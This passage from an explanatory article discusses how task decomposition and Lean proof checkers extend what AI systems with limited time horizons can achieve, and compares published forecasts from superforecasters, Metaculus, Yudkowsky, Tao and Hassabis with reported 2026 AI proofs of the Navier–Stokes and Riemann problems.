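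The formula is simplified and probably optimistic. A system may always fail on some tasks near its horizon, as GPT-5 did, and more attempts at those tasks would not help. OpenAI's agents also shared ideas, so they did not make 10,000 separate attempts.

Dividing a problem into parts also reduces the gap. If each agent in OpenAI's run did about half a working year of thinking, the longest chain of reasoning was around 1,000 hours, only six doublings above 16 hours. If each doubling takes 89 days, a system would reach a 1,000-hour horizon in about 18 months, late in 2027. By the formula, a system with a 16-hour horizon would already complete a 1,000-hour task about once in 64 attempts.

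A checker for each part makes an even larger difference. Suppose a proof would take a person 80,000 hours and consists of 5,000 lemmas of 16 hours each. A system that proves each lemma half the time, and has no way to detect its failures, would have about a one in 10^1505 chance of getting them all right. If Lean rejected the failures, the system would need about two attempts per lemma, or about 10,000 in total. But somebody has to choose the right 5,000 lemmas, and this may be the hardest part of the work.

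In the Riemann proof, Alpöge did some of that choosing. METR's measure leaves out this kind of help because the systems METR tests work alone. A model with a short horizon can contribute to a very long project if an expert keeps giving it the next suitable task, and a company can supply an expert much sooner than it can double the model's horizon 12 times.

The horizon may still be a fair guide to what a system can do, or even an overestimate, for work that has no checker and does not divide neatly into parts. A system that tries to run a ten-year research programme alone cannot make 15,000 attempts and keep the best one.

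### What forecasters expected

The published forecasts for the Millennium problems are hard to compare because they refer to different events. The superforecasters' 10% estimate for another solution by the end of 2026 came from interviews by the Forecasting Research Institute, according to Understanding AI. The institute had asked its regular panel of experts and superforecasters for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

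The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* defines the terms of that question. AI's contribution counted as substantial if five specialists would agree that it was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. A problem counted as solved only if the Clay Mathematics Institute had recognised the solution, after a wait of at least two years. The median forecasts for 2030 were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

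Under these rules, neither the Navier–Stokes proof nor the Riemann proof can count before late 2028. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, gave only 2% for 2027 for this reason, and he will almost certainly be right about Clay even though AI produced both proofs in 2026. Low forecasts on such questions partly reflect what forecasters expect of committees. Asking when somebody would find a proof that passes Lean would have better tested what people expected of AI.

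Metaculus forecasters had been more optimistic about the problems themselves. By early 2025, 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which counts solutions with or without AI. Another question on the site, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), stood at 38% in a later copy. The strictest version, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Only 17 forecasters answered it, giving a median date of December 2035 and about a one-in-four chance that it would happen before 2030. The Riemann proof does not meet that standard, because Alpöge guided the work and no journal has published it.

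On the Riemann hypothesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035" a week before the announcement, in a post that thezvi reproduces. Terence Tao's guess in October was later, though reports differ on what he said. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he suggested humans and AI might solve it by 2050. The New Indian Express reports that he thought people and machines together could not be expected to solve it before 2050, and that they would need a new kind of AI and new mathematics. A proof in 2026 contradicts only the second version. In both versions, Tao, one of the people best placed to judge, did not expect a proof the following month.

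Mayland came closer than most of the panel, with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced his forecast most. Hassabis had said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, which pointed to the middle of 2026. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.
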